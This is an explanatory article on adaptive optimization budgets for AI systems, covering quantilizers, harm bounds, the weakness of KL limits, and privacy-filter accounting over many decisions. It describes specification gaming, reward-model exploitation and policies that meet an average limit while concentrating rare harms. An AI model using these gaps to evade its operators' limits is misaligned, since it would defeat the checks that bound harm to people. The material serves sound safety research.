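# Adaptive optimization budgets that tighten or loosen with deployment evidence

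## What is an optimization budget, and why change it during deployment?

An optimization budget limits how strongly an AI system may select for high-scoring actions, measured against a base distribution, which is a reference pattern of behaviour whose risks the operators roughly understand. The base distribution might be imitation of skilled people or the policy (the rule that turns situations into actions) of an earlier system with a long history of use. A system that reproduces the base distribution exactly is about as dangerous as whatever it copies, and no more useful. If it instead searches freely for the highest-scoring action, it may be much more useful, but its operators have no basis for estimating how often it will do harm. The budget sets a point between imitation and free search, and an adaptive budget moves that point as results come in during deployment.

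Optimization budgets are among the proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, in which a developer states an upper bound on the probability of harm and the assumptions behind it. They need fewer assumptions than most such proposals. They require only a rate of harm for the base distribution, which someone must supply, and a limit on departures from that distribution. They don't require a model of how actions affect the world or a list of forbidden outcomes.

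### Why strong selection makes rare harms common

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and its operators score each action by how much disk space it frees. Human administrators mostly take actions that score modestly, such as compressing logs. Once in a million decisions, say, an administrator deletes the only copy of the customer records by mistake, which scores highly because it frees a lot of space.

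An agent that imitates administrators will make this mistake as rarely as they do. Suppose the agent instead draws 100 candidate actions from the base distribution and carries out the one with the highest score. If the deletion outscores everything else, the agent will carry it out whenever it is among the candidates, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With a million candidates, the probability is about 63%. An agent that searches every possible action and takes the highest-scoring one deletes the records every time. Only the strength of selection changes between these cases, while the scoring rule stays the same.

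This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The most important one for budgets is extremal Goodhart, in which the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range of behaviour but not outside it. Weak selection stays within that range, so an observer may see no sign of the problem until selection is strong enough to go beyond it.

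The reversal can happen even without rare disasters. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a toy problem with 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but swing between extremes, and one reliably gives about 0.9. An agent tries options at random, then imitates only the choices whose reward exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the reliable option exceeds it and the others mostly don't. Once the threshold is higher than the reliable option's usual reward, the remaining choices are mostly lucky draws from the volatile options, and the agent does worse than if it had not filtered its choices at all.

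### Quantilizers and their harm bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the q-quantilizer as a way to optimize without fully maximizing. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected score and keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability, so a common action takes up more of the fraction than a rare one. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. When q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer, though only over actions in the base distribution.

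The safety property follows from the arithmetic of discarding. Dropping all but a fraction q of the probability multiplies what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Add up the probabilities of all actions, each weighted by its chance of causing harm, and the same factor carries through:

probability of harm ≤ base harm rate ÷ q

Selecting from the top 10% of actions therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of selecting from the base distribution, and selecting from the top 1% causes at most 100 times, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work. The bound holds even if every harmful action scores well enough to be in the top group, and nobody has to recognize harmful actions in advance.

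Operators can solve the formula for the fraction q. Demski and Garrabrant describe setting q to the average error under the trusted distribution divided by the acceptable risk. If the base harm rate is 1 in a million per decision and the operators tolerate 1 in 10,000, q is 1/100, and the system may draw from the best 1% of base actions.

The same limit can be written as a likelihood-ratio cap, under which the optimized policy makes no action more than 100 times as probable as the base distribution does. It can also be measured in bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of the cap. A cap of 100 is about 6.6 bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify one item among a hundred. Bits are convenient because each extra one doubles the harm bound.

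A quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any policy that respects the cap, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to the cap and gives the others none. The cap has to apply to every action because operators who know only the average harm rate can't rule out that all the harm lies in a single action. If it does, a policy that makes that action 500 times as likely as the base distribution does would multiply the harm by 500.

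The bound applies to harm, not overall value. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits the designer's true objective into the explicit score and a hidden remainder, and shows that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance only when the hidden part has an upper limit. Without that limit, the base distribution might look acceptable on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden losses. Selecting on the explicit score could then remove the benefits and keep the losses. Counting only harmful events avoids this problem because it leaves out benefits, but operators who want the system to be worth running still have to consider the lost benefits.

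A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling avoids this problem when the budget is small. If a system draws 100 candidate actions and picks among them by any rule, it can choose an action only if it drew that action, so the probability of choosing it is at most 100 times its base probability. This guarantees the cap, but the computation needed grows with the cap, and searching through a million candidates for each decision is rarely practical. For stronger selection, developers train the preference for high scores into the model itself and usually limit optimization in a different way.

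### Why a limit on the average is weaker

That usual limit is on KL divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between the optimized policy and the base, taken over the actions the optimized policy chooses. It suits training because developers can estimate an average from samples, whereas a cap concerns the single worst action, which may never turn up in a sample. The two limits can coincide, as they do for a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%, which has a maximum likelihood ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of exactly ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar ceiling on KL divergence, ln N, for a softened version of picking the best of N candidates.

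But a policy can satisfy the average while breaking the cap enormously. Let p be the base harm rate and a the probability of harm under the optimized policy. The cheapest way to reach a, in KL terms, is to scale up all harmful actions by one common factor and scale down everything else by another. The divergence is then

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With p at 1 in a million, this is approximately 13.8a minus an entropy term, −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a), that never exceeds 0.7. If the total is limited to 4.6, a can reach about 0.38, where the entropy term is 0.66 and 13.8 × 0.38 − 0.66 ≈ 4.6. So a policy within the limit can cause the harm in 38% of its decisions, compared with 0.01% under the likelihood-ratio cap. It makes the harmful actions about 380,000 times as likely and behaves like the base distribution the rest of the time, which adds almost nothing to the average.

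Russo studies chi-squared divergence, the variance of the likelihood ratio under the base distribution, which penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, does much worse than KL. The table shows the worst case for the one-in-a-million harm under each limit, when that limit is just loose enough to admit the top-1% quantilizer.

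| Limit | Setting | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | about 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | about 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | about 99% |

Russo proves that a rare action with base probability δ can reach a probability of order √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit, and of order 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, which hardly shrinks as the action gets rarer. To guarantee the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the KL limit would have to be about 0.00036 nats, which allows almost no selection.

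These figures are upper limits, and training need not find the worst policy that a KL limit allows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare, then some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with a KL divergence close to zero and are no more useful than the base model. The open-source reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. They also searched for text that one of these reward models would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable under the base model (a log-probability near −1,340) that using it in just 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. KL limits therefore do restrict behaviour this unlikely, but a limit of 4.6 nats would still allow the string in about 1 output in 300, far above a tolerance of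 1 in 10,000.

### Why the number would change

The cap of 100 was calculated from a tolerance, which operators choose, and a base harm rate, which they had to guess before launch. The guess is especially doubtful when the base distribution is a learned imitation. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people it copies would never take. It therefore gives those actions some probability, which selection can then amplify. In their formal model, more training data helps little because simple events without precedent keep occurring. When they fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty, they found bad though not catastrophic behaviour of the kind the theory predicts. A harm rate measured on people may therefore be far too low for the model that imitates them.

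Tasks also differ in how much they benefit from selection. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated environments where the explicit score was a poor guide to the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was scored on its forward lean, and selecting from the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two, a car-driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Full optimization of the score failed in all three; the robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. A single cap for every task would add risk on tasks where selection brings no benefit.

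If an incident leads the operators to raise their estimate of the base harm rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the cap drops from 100 to 10 (3.3 bits). At an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the cap is 1, and the system may only imitate the base distribution. If the estimate rises any further, even imitation exceeds the tolerance, and the operators must either use a different base distribution or not deploy the system.

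An adaptive scheme forms a loop. The budget limits how far behaviour can depart from the base, operators use the outcomes of that behaviour to revise their estimate of the harm rate, and they set the next budget by comparing the new estimate with the tolerance. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the weight of a KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. This resembles an adaptive budget, but the target does not depend on whether anything has gone wrong.

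The budget shapes the evidence that operators use to revise it, which makes the loop harder than it sounds. Under a cap of 10, the system seldom takes the actions that a cap of 100 would favour, so operators have the least evidence about the actions they most need to assess. Demski and Garrabrant have a related worry that turning up the acceptable-risk setting will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

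The quantilizer's harm bound, its optimality under the cap and the weakness of KL limits are established theory. Research on data privacy has also established methods for keeping a total valid when each amount used depends on earlier results. Applying those methods to optimization budgets, and letting deployment evidence set the cap, is a synthesis. Taylor's bound takes the base harm rate as given and q as fixed, and combining the theorems about the separate parts does not give a theorem about the whole loop.

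The synthesis has to prove more for some budget changes than for others. Suppose the operators tolerate a total chance of harm of 1 in 100 over 100 decisions, and begin with a cap of 100 on each decision. If half the decisions turn out to be routine, the operators could let the system merely imitate on those 50 and raise the cap to 199 on the rest. The harm bounds still sum to 1 in 100, provided that the base harm rate holds at every decision whatever came before. This reallocation of the budget relies on the same estimate of the base harm rate as the original plan, so whether it is legitimate is a question of accounting.

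Raising a budget carries a different risk, because the new cap is only as good as the estimate behind it. Suppose that after a quiet year the operators conclude that the base harm rate is 1 in 10 million, and they raise the cap on every decision to 1,000. They keep the same tolerance and divide correctly, but if the true rate is still 1 in a million, the system may now cause harm in 1 decision in 1,000, ten times what they meant to accept. Checking how they spend the budget would not reveal the error.

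## How can a total be guaranteed when each expenditure depends on earlier results?

The operators who shifted selection from routine decisions to demanding ones stayed within their total by adding up harm bounds. But they set some of the caps only after learning which decisions were routine, and many theorems about totals apply only when every amount is fixed beforehand. Researchers in differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about sensitive data, have worked out which guarantees about totals still hold when amounts depend on earlier results, and how much weaker this flexibility makes them.

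### Privacy loss and how it accumulates

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease without revealing whether any particular person has it. It can add random noise to the count. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's entry, and a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

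P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one person's entry can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the change is at most about 1%. The hospital can meet this limit by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, so the published count will typically be off by about 100 patients.

The privacy loss of a particular output a is ln(P[M(x) = a] / P[M(x′) = a]). This is a log-likelihood ratio, and a selection cap limits the same kind of quantity. An observer who started with even odds between the two datasets and then saw an output with a loss of 3 would put the odds at about 20 to 1 in favor of x. If δ = 0, the loss lies between −ε and ε for every output. To prove that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, it is enough to show that the loss stays within those limits with probability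 at least 1 − δ.

Composition theorems give the total for several queries on the same data. Under basic composition the parameters add, so k queries at ε each cost kε. That is pessimistic, because the loss reaches kε only if every noisy answer leans as far as possible in the same direction. In practice the losses mostly cancel. They behave like a random walk whose steps are no longer than ε and whose average step is only about ε²/2. Advanced composition takes advantage of the cancellation. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) states it in this form, for any δ′ > 0 and queries with δ = 0:

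total ε = √(2 ln(1/δ′) · Σεᵢ²) + Σ εᵢ(e^εᵢ − 1)/(e^εᵢ + 1)

The total holds except for a failure allowance of δ′. The square-root term covers the walk's fluctuations, and the other term covers its drift, which is very nearly Σεᵢ²/2 when the parameters are small. The total for many small queries therefore grows with the square root of their number.

### The analyst who stops at a threshold

Both theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but the number of questions and the parameters of each one must be fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) pointed out this condition, which people had generally overlooked.

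One example is an analyst who asks counting questions one after another, each answered with the same amount of noise, until an answer passes a threshold. No total fixed beforehand covers this procedure, because the answers could stay below the threshold for any number of questions. If the analyst happens to stop after 40 questions, a composition theorem with k = 40 does not apply, because it assumes the analyst committed to 40 questions in advance, and this analyst stopped at 40 because of what the data showed.

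Stopping is equivalent to setting ε to zero for every later question, so a variable number of questions is a special case of letting the analyst choose each parameter based on earlier results. Rogers and colleagues first had to ask what a privacy guarantee could mean in this setting, because the parameters that would normally state it are now random.

### The composition game, filters and odometers

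Their answer begins with a game between an adversary and a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1. In each round:

1. The adversary names two neighbouring datasets, a pair of parameters (εᵢ, δᵢ) and an algorithm that satisfies them. All of these choices may depend on every earlier output.
2. The algorithm runs on the first dataset if b = 0 and on the second if b = 1.
3. The adversary receives the output.

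The adversary's view consists of the outputs and any coins the adversary tossed. The privacy loss of a view v is ln(P[v given b = 0] / P[v given b = 1]). By the chain rule of probability, this loss equals the sum of the losses in each round, each calculated given what came before. The game can have so many rounds that their number does not effectively limit the adversary.

A privacy filter is a stopping rule for this game. It takes a target (ε, δ) set in advance and outputs "continue" or "halt" based on the parameters used so far. It is valid if, against every adversary, the probability that the absolute loss exceeds ε while the output is still "continue" is at most δ. The analyst enters each query's parameters before running it, so the filter halts before a query that would break the limit. The whole interaction is then (ε, δ)-differentially private, however the analyst chose the queries.

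A privacy odometer takes only a failure probability δ. After each round it outputs a number calculated from the parameters so far. The odometer is valid if, against every adversary, the probability that the absolute loss ever exceeds the current number is at most δ. The bound has to hold at all rounds at once because the adversary may stop at any of them. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that a filter provides an ordinary guarantee in advance and an odometer does not. A valid odometer can climb to 50 because it does not limit the loss.

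Filters and odometers also work when several analyses run at once. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, prove that every valid filter or odometer for single-answer queries extends to interactive analyses, even when an adversary interleaves their questions. This holds for (ε, δ) accounting and for two common alternatives. Their definition of an odometer differs slightly from the original. It requires that, for every level of loss, the interaction up to the cutoff where the reported loss reaches that level satisfies differential privacy at that level.

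Programmers can already use both devices through *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021), a Python library that tracks privacy loss as a program runs. After two noisy counts, each at ε = 1, for instance, the odometer shows a total of 2. The library is designed for honest programmers who make mistakes, and a malicious one could bypass it.

### Adding up is safe, but the tighter formula is not

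The simplest way to build a filter or an odometer is to add up the parameters the analyst used. Rogers and colleagues prove that this is valid for both. When every δᵢ is zero, the loss in round i is at most εᵢ whatever the output, so the total loss is at most Σεᵢ along every possible history, whatever strategy the analyst uses. Non-zero δᵢ need a separate running sum with its own limit.

Putting the same realized parameters into advanced composition does not work in general, because its square-root term relies on a probability bound that holds only at a round fixed in advance. At any one such round, the loss exceeds the bound with probability at most δ. But an adversary can watch the running loss and stop as soon as it exceeds the bound, and the probability that this happens at some round can be well above δ.

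Rogers and colleagues construct such an adversary. For a dataset of n entries, it uses up to n queries with ε = 1/n, each reporting the hidden bit correctly with slightly better than even odds. The loss in each round is either +1/n or −1/n. The adversary stops once the running loss, minus its expected drift, exceeds a constant times ε√(t ln(ln n/δ)), where t is the number of rounds so far. This happens with probability at least δ. Neighbouring rounds have almost the same running loss, so the proof looks only at rounds spaced by a constant factor. There are on the order of log n of those, which gives the adversary about log n separate chances to exceed the threshold and explains why log n appears next to 1/δ in the bound.

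The odometer that Rogers and colleagues built exceeds the advanced-composition rate by a factor of at most √(log log n), up to constants. They prove that some such factor is unavoidable, so no valid odometer can always match that rate. The factor is usually small. With a million entries and δ at 1 in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and ln(ln n/δ) is 16.4, so the square-root term grows by about 9%. The gap disappears if δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it typically is in privacy applications.

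A filter avoids this factor because it enforces a single total chosen beforehand. The filter in the 2016 paper achieved the advanced-composition rate, though with worse constants.

### Tracking the sum of squares

Whitehouse and colleagues removed the loss in the constants. They stopped measuring progress by the number of queries and used V = Σεᵢ² instead, which they describe as "intrinsic time". If every query has δᵢ = 0, their filter lets the analyst continue as long as

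√(2 ln(1/δ) · V) + V/2 ≤ ε

where V already includes the next query. For small parameters this is practically the advanced-composition formula, but it now holds when the analyst chooses each εᵢ in response to earlier answers.

The proof relies on a martingale argument. Take any number λ > 1. For a query that satisfies εᵢ-differential privacy, the expected value of e^((λ−1) × loss), given everything that happened before, is at most e^(λ(λ−1)εᵢ²/2). Now define

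Mₙ = exp((λ − 1) × total loss after n queries − λ(λ − 1)Vₙ/2)

This quantity starts at 1, and whatever has happened so far, its expected value after the next query is no higher than its current value. This makes it a supermartingale, the standard example of which is a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. The analyst may change εᵢ from query to query but must choose it before the answer arrives, so the amount subtracted for that query is fixed before the random part occurs.

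By the optional stopping theorem, no stopping rule that uses only the past can raise the expected value of M above its starting value of 1. The filter is such a rule, and it keeps V below a ceiling V* when it halts. So the expected value of e^((λ−1) × total loss) is at most e^(λ(λ−1)V*/2). A very large loss would make the exponential huge, so large losses must be rare to keep its expected value within this bound. Choosing the best λ gives the filter's formula.

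The argument also explains the difference between filters and odometers. Each λ gives a bound on the loss that is a straight line in V and is tight near only one value of V. A filter's total is fixed in advance, so λ can be chosen to make the line tight where it needs to be, whereas an odometer's bound has to be reasonably tight everywhere. Whitehouse and colleagues offer three odometer bounds: a single line for people who know roughly what total they expect, a mixture that gives up some tightness at any one point to do well over a range, and a stitched bound that grows most slowly in the long run. None is best for all values of V, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later.

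### A worked example

Suppose an analyst asks queries with ε = 0.01 each and wants a total ε of 3 and a δ of one in a million. Adding up the ε values allows 3/0.01 = 300 queries.

For the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues, ln(1/δ) = ln(1,000,000) = 13.816, and twice this is 27.63. The largest permitted V solves

V/2 + √(27.63 V) = 3

Substituting s = √V gives s²/2 + 5.2565s − 3 = 0. The positive solution is s = −5.2565 + √(27.63 + 6) = 0.5427, so V = 0.2945. Each query adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to V, so the filter allows 2,945 queries, almost ten times as many as addition allows.

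The table compares this with the filter that Rogers and colleagues published in 2016 and with exact composition, which tracks the whole probability distribution of the loss instead of summarizing each query by its ε. The figure for exact composition uses a normal approximation.

| Method | Queries allowed | Valid if parameters depend on results? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 300 | Yes |
| Filter of Rogers and colleagues | about 1,300 | Yes |
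| Filter of Whitehouse and colleagues | 2,945 | Yes |
| Exact composition | about 4,200 | Not in general |

The analyst can change ε from one query to the next. After 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01, V is 0.1, which leaves 0.1945. If the answers so far suggest that one precise measurement would settle the matter, the analyst can use nearly all of the remainder on a single query with ε = 0.44. If they suggest a long search, the remainder allows about 7,780 queries at ε = 0.005. Either choice keeps the total at 3.

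The filter allows more queries than addition only when each query's ε is below about 0.1. Halving ε doubles the number that addition allows and quadruples the number that the filter allows. A single query with ε = 1 would use more than three times the permitted V, while addition would allow three such queries.

An odometer for the same queries gives somewhat higher figures. The mixture version, with its tuning parameter at 0.01, gives 0.76 after 100 queries, 1.87 after 1,000 and 3.22 after 2,945. With the number of queries fixed in advance, advanced composition gives 0.53, 1.71 and 3.00. The odometer's final figure is about 7% higher because the analyst did not have to set a total in advance.

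### Exact accounting can fail when choices depend on results

The gap between 2,945 and 4,200 is a reason to want a filter that uses exact composition. Two groups showed in 2026 that the obvious design, the natural filter, is not valid in general. It computes the exact combined loss of the queries chosen so far plus the next one, and halts if that loss would exceed the budget.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an observer has to guess which of two equally likely datasets produced the answers. The first query returns nothing half the time, and otherwise points to the right dataset with probability 90%. The observer may then ask for a weak hint, which is right 60% of the time, or enter a lottery, which reveals the right dataset with probability 15% and otherwise returns nothing.

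| Second query | Accuracy after a blank | Accuracy after a 90% pointer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the weak hint | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Always the lottery | 57.5% | 91.5% | 74.5% |
| The better one each time | 60% | 91.5% | 75.75% |

After a blank, the weak hint is more useful than the lottery. After a strong pointer, the weak hint is useless because it can never outweigh what the observer already knows, while the lottery might still reveal the truth. The smallest budget that covers both fixed plans limits the observer to 75% accuracy. The natural filter approves either second query because each one, combined with the first, is within the budget. But an observer who chooses the second query based on the first answer exceeds the 75% limit.

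Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, describe the general case with a Bellman equation, the standard tool for working out the value of a sequence of choices. Write L for the exact loss distribution of a query, ⊕ for composition and sup for the smallest loss distribution that is at least as bad as everything in a set. The worst-case loss under any filter then satisfies

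worst case = sup over permitted L of (L ⊕ worst case of what the filter permits after L)

Suppose the analyst must begin with query L₁ and may follow it with either L₁ or L₂. The natural filter checks L₁ ⊕ L₁ and L₁ ⊕ L₂ separately, but the adversary can achieve L₁ ⊕ sup{L₁, L₂}, which may be worse than both. This can't happen with ordinary numbers, because a + max(b, c) equals max(a + b, a + c), so filters that track a single number, such as Σεᵢ or Σεᵢ², remain valid.

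The important condition is that the queries can be ranked. One query dominates another if adding randomness to the first's answers can reproduce the second's, which makes the first at least as revealing for every purpose. Neither the weak hint nor the lottery dominates the other. Regehr and colleagues call a filter free if the budget it enforces also bounds the true loss, even when queries are chosen adaptively. They prove that, apart from some degenerate queries, the natural filter is free for every budget only when the queries and all their compositions are totally ordered, meaning that in any pair one dominates the other.

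Few useful families of queries pass this test. Queries with exactly Gaussian loss do, because their composition is also Gaussian, with its strength given by a single number. General (ε, δ) queries fail, even with an (ε, δ) budget. In their worst-case form, pure ε-differentially private queries (δ = 0) are totally ordered by ε, and the natural filter is free for two of them. With three or more, it can still fail for some budgets, because one strong query may not be comparable to two weaker ones combined.

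Regehr and colleagues also limit how badly the natural filter can fail. For up to k symmetric queries (those for which the two datasets are equally hard to tell apart in either direction) and a budget of (ε, δ), the interaction still satisfies differential privacy with parameters χ(ε + 1) and χδ. The multiplier χ is of order (log k + log(1 + 1/ε)) · log(1/δ), so it grows slowly with the number of queries, but it is too large to be of much practical use. For the 2,945 queries in the example above, the expression is about 114 without the unspecified constant, enough to turn a total of 3 into several hundred. Regehr and colleagues did not try to optimize the multiplier and expect that a more careful proof could replace the product of logarithms with a sum.

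A more practical remedy is to track how much of the budget remains instead of how much has been used. After each query L, a residue filter replaces the budget B with a smaller budget B′ for which B′ ⊕ L is no worse than B. Any filter meeting this condition is valid, because the remaining budget covers every continuation, including one that depends on the latest answer. Simple addition and the earlier filter for Gaussian budgets both meet it. A new Gaussian filter uses the largest Gaussian remainder that satisfies the condition. On average it allows about 57% more pure queries than the earlier one, and asymptotically as many as a plan fixed in advance. This result applies when the queries are small and the total is large, so it doesn't establish that an analyst with a total of 3 could recover all 4,200 queries.

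Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same negative result in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. They describe each query by a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false-negative rate achievable at each false-positive rate when someone tries to tell the two datasets apart. Their counterexample uses subsampled Gaussian queries, the main building block of private machine learning. Two possible continuations have curves that cross, so one reveals more at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. An adversary who chooses between them after seeing the first result can exceed a budget that each continuation alone stays within.

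Regehr and colleagues found a gap in this parallel work's proof of the converse theorem, which says that the natural filter must fail for some budget whenever the relevant curves are not totally ordered. The proof used an assumption about unbounded losses to justify a step that does not follow from it. Tran and colleagues have since acknowledged the gap and revised the assumptions and the proof. The revised theorem requires a query whose curve has a smoothly changing slope, so unlike the theorem of Regehr and colleagues, it does not generally cover queries with discrete noise. The gap never affected the counterexample, and both groups agree that the natural filter is invalid in general.

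Tran and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem for losses under fully adaptive choice, and use it to build an approximate filter for subsampled Gaussian queries. The approximation becomes accurate when each query samples almost none or almost all of the data. In their simulations, however, it underestimates the loss at a sampling rate of 10%, so an analyst who relied on it at that rate could exceed the budget without knowing.

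### Using the results themselves

All the valid filters described so far use the queries' parameters and ignore the answers, except where an answer influences the analyst's next choice, so *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) calls them mechanism-level filters. They deduct the full ε = 0.01 from the budget for a query even if its answer happened to reveal nothing, and it might seem wasteful not to return that amount.

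Sophie Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, measure how much a filter can gain from more information. They compare procedures that use only the plan written before the interaction, those that also use the queries actually chosen, and those that use the outputs as well. Each addition can bring an arbitrarily large improvement. In one of their constructions, each query has a small probability, of order θ, of causing any privacy loss. A filter that uses the outputs can stop after the first loss, which allows on the order of 1/θ queries. A filter that uses only the chosen queries has to allow for the possibility that the loss has already occurred, so the number it permits stays bounded however small θ becomes.

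Refunds are risky because a decision to stop that depends on the outputs is related to what those outputs reveal. Taylor and colleagues report that natural-looking rules based on the actual loss can break the guarantee. They also prove that a deterministic filter that relies only on the accumulated loss and the rules for current and future releases cannot both guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every process and be even minimally useful. Randomization helps in some cases. If always permitting a risky release would violate the guarantee, a filter may be able to permit it with a probability small enough to stay within δ.

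## Can the same accounting limit optimization over many decisions?

The simplest privacy filter, which adds up limits on a log-likelihood ratio, also works for a system that selects actions. Here the ratio is between the optimized policy and the base policy, and the total limits the probability of any harm over a run of decisions. That limit grows exponentially with the total, so it soon becomes too loose to use. Long deployments need a second accounting method, which covers fewer kinds of harm and relies more heavily on the base policy.

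### Limiting a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the sequence of situations the system meets and actions it takes in one run. Suppose a rule sets a likelihood-ratio cap before each action, and the cap can depend on the whole history so far. The only requirement is that the natural logarithms of the caps sum to at most B along every possible trajectory.

The probability of a trajectory is a product with two factors for each step. One is the probability that the policy picks the action, given the history. The other is the probability that the environment responds as it does, given the history and the action. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio between the two probabilities of the trajectory. What remains is the product of the likelihood ratios for the actions, which is at most e^B. Adding up all the trajectories that contain a harm gives

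probability of harm under the optimized policy ≤ e^B × probability of harm under the base policy

If B is in bits, the factor is 2^B.

The inequality still holds when caps depend on earlier results. Each trajectory contains the history that determined its caps, so its caps are fixed numbers and the inequality applies to each trajectory separately. Unlike the tighter privacy filters, this filter requires no martingale argument and no allowance for failure.

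A privacy filter has to halt when the next query would exceed its total budget, but an optimizing system can revert to the base policy instead. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the system can keep working without using more of the budget. The base policy's probability of harm still has to cover the entire run, including the part after the system reverts.

The cancellation assumes that the environment responds to the actions and not to the policy behind them. If customers learn that an optimizer is setting prices and start probing it for weaknesses, the environment's factors no longer match.

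### Long episodes exhaust the total

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning in an unknown environment. They start from a base policy that breaks a safety rule with probability at most ε_base per episode, and they cap the likelihood ratio at α on each of T steps. The new policy then breaks the rule with probability at most

ε_base × α^T

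Their theorem allows a different cap at each step but fixes the caps in advance. The argument above extends it to caps that depend on the history. The theorem also covers changes in the environment, which count toward the same total as changes in the policy. If each of the environment's responses became up to 1% more likely than during testing, the bound would grow by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, even with no optimization.

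In Cloete and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without first entering a hazard. About 10,000 test runs of the base policy gave an ε_base of 0.009. They then optimized for speed and, at every step, replaced the faster policy with the closest one that satisfied the cap. The theoretical bound rose from 0.009 at α = 1 to 1 at about α = 1.25, where it stops being informative. Over the same range, bounds calculated from 1,000 test episodes at each setting stayed near 0.025. That figure is higher than 0.009 partly because of the smaller sample, since at α = 1 the policy is still the base policy.

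The guaranteed range allowed only a small improvement. At α = 1.12, where the bound is about 0.1, the average successful episode fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At α = 100, it fell to about 12.0 steps for a policy trained under the cap, and the test-based bound was still near 0.025. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and capped only afterwards took about 11.3 steps, but its average path ran through the hazard. The theoretical bound is the same for both policies because it depends only on the cap.

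Cloete and colleagues warn that for any α above 1, the bound eventually reaches 1 as episodes get longer, and they recommend the method for short episodes. They shortened their own episodes by having the robot choose actions a tenth as often as the simulator's default and by cutting the time limit from 100 steps to 21. A base rate of 0.009 leaves log₂(1/0.009) = 6.8 bits for the entire episode before the bound reaches 1, or about a third of a bit per step over 21 steps. With the same 6.8 bits spread over 100 steps, α could be only about 1.05.

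They argue in their appendix that the bound is exact only when α is 1, but for some harms it is exact at much higher caps. Suppose a harm occurs only if the system picks the first of two options 21 times in a row, and the base policy picks each option half the time. The base policy then causes the harm in one run in 2^21, or about 1 in 2 million. A policy with a cap of 2 is allowed to pick the first option every time. The harm is then certain, or 2^21 times as likely, so the factor α^T is exact. Operators who know nothing more about the harm can't safely use a smaller factor.

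### The square-root saving does not carry over

In differential privacy, advanced composition avoids this kind of growth because each loss is bounded above and below, and the losses partly cancel. A quantilizer's losses don't cancel, because the log-likelihood ratio is ln(1/q) for every action it keeps (except perhaps one at the boundary). The actions it discards have a likelihood ratio of zero, but it never samples them, so they can't lower the total. After 1,000 draws from the top half, the likelihood ratio for the trajectory is 2^1000, or about 10^301.

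A much gentler policy could use the square-root formula. Suppose the optimized policy never changes the probability of any action by more than about 1% in either direction. Over 1,000 decisions, simple addition gives a total of 10, which multiplies the base probability of harm by about 22,000. Advanced composition with a failure allowance of one in a million gives a total of 1.71, which multiplies the base probability by about 5.5 and then adds one in a million. But such a policy barely optimizes, since it can raise the chance of choosing an action from the better half only from 50% to 50.5%, or five more good choices in 1,000 decisions. The failure allowance is itself a probability of harm, so it has to be small compared with the probability of harm the operators will tolerate.

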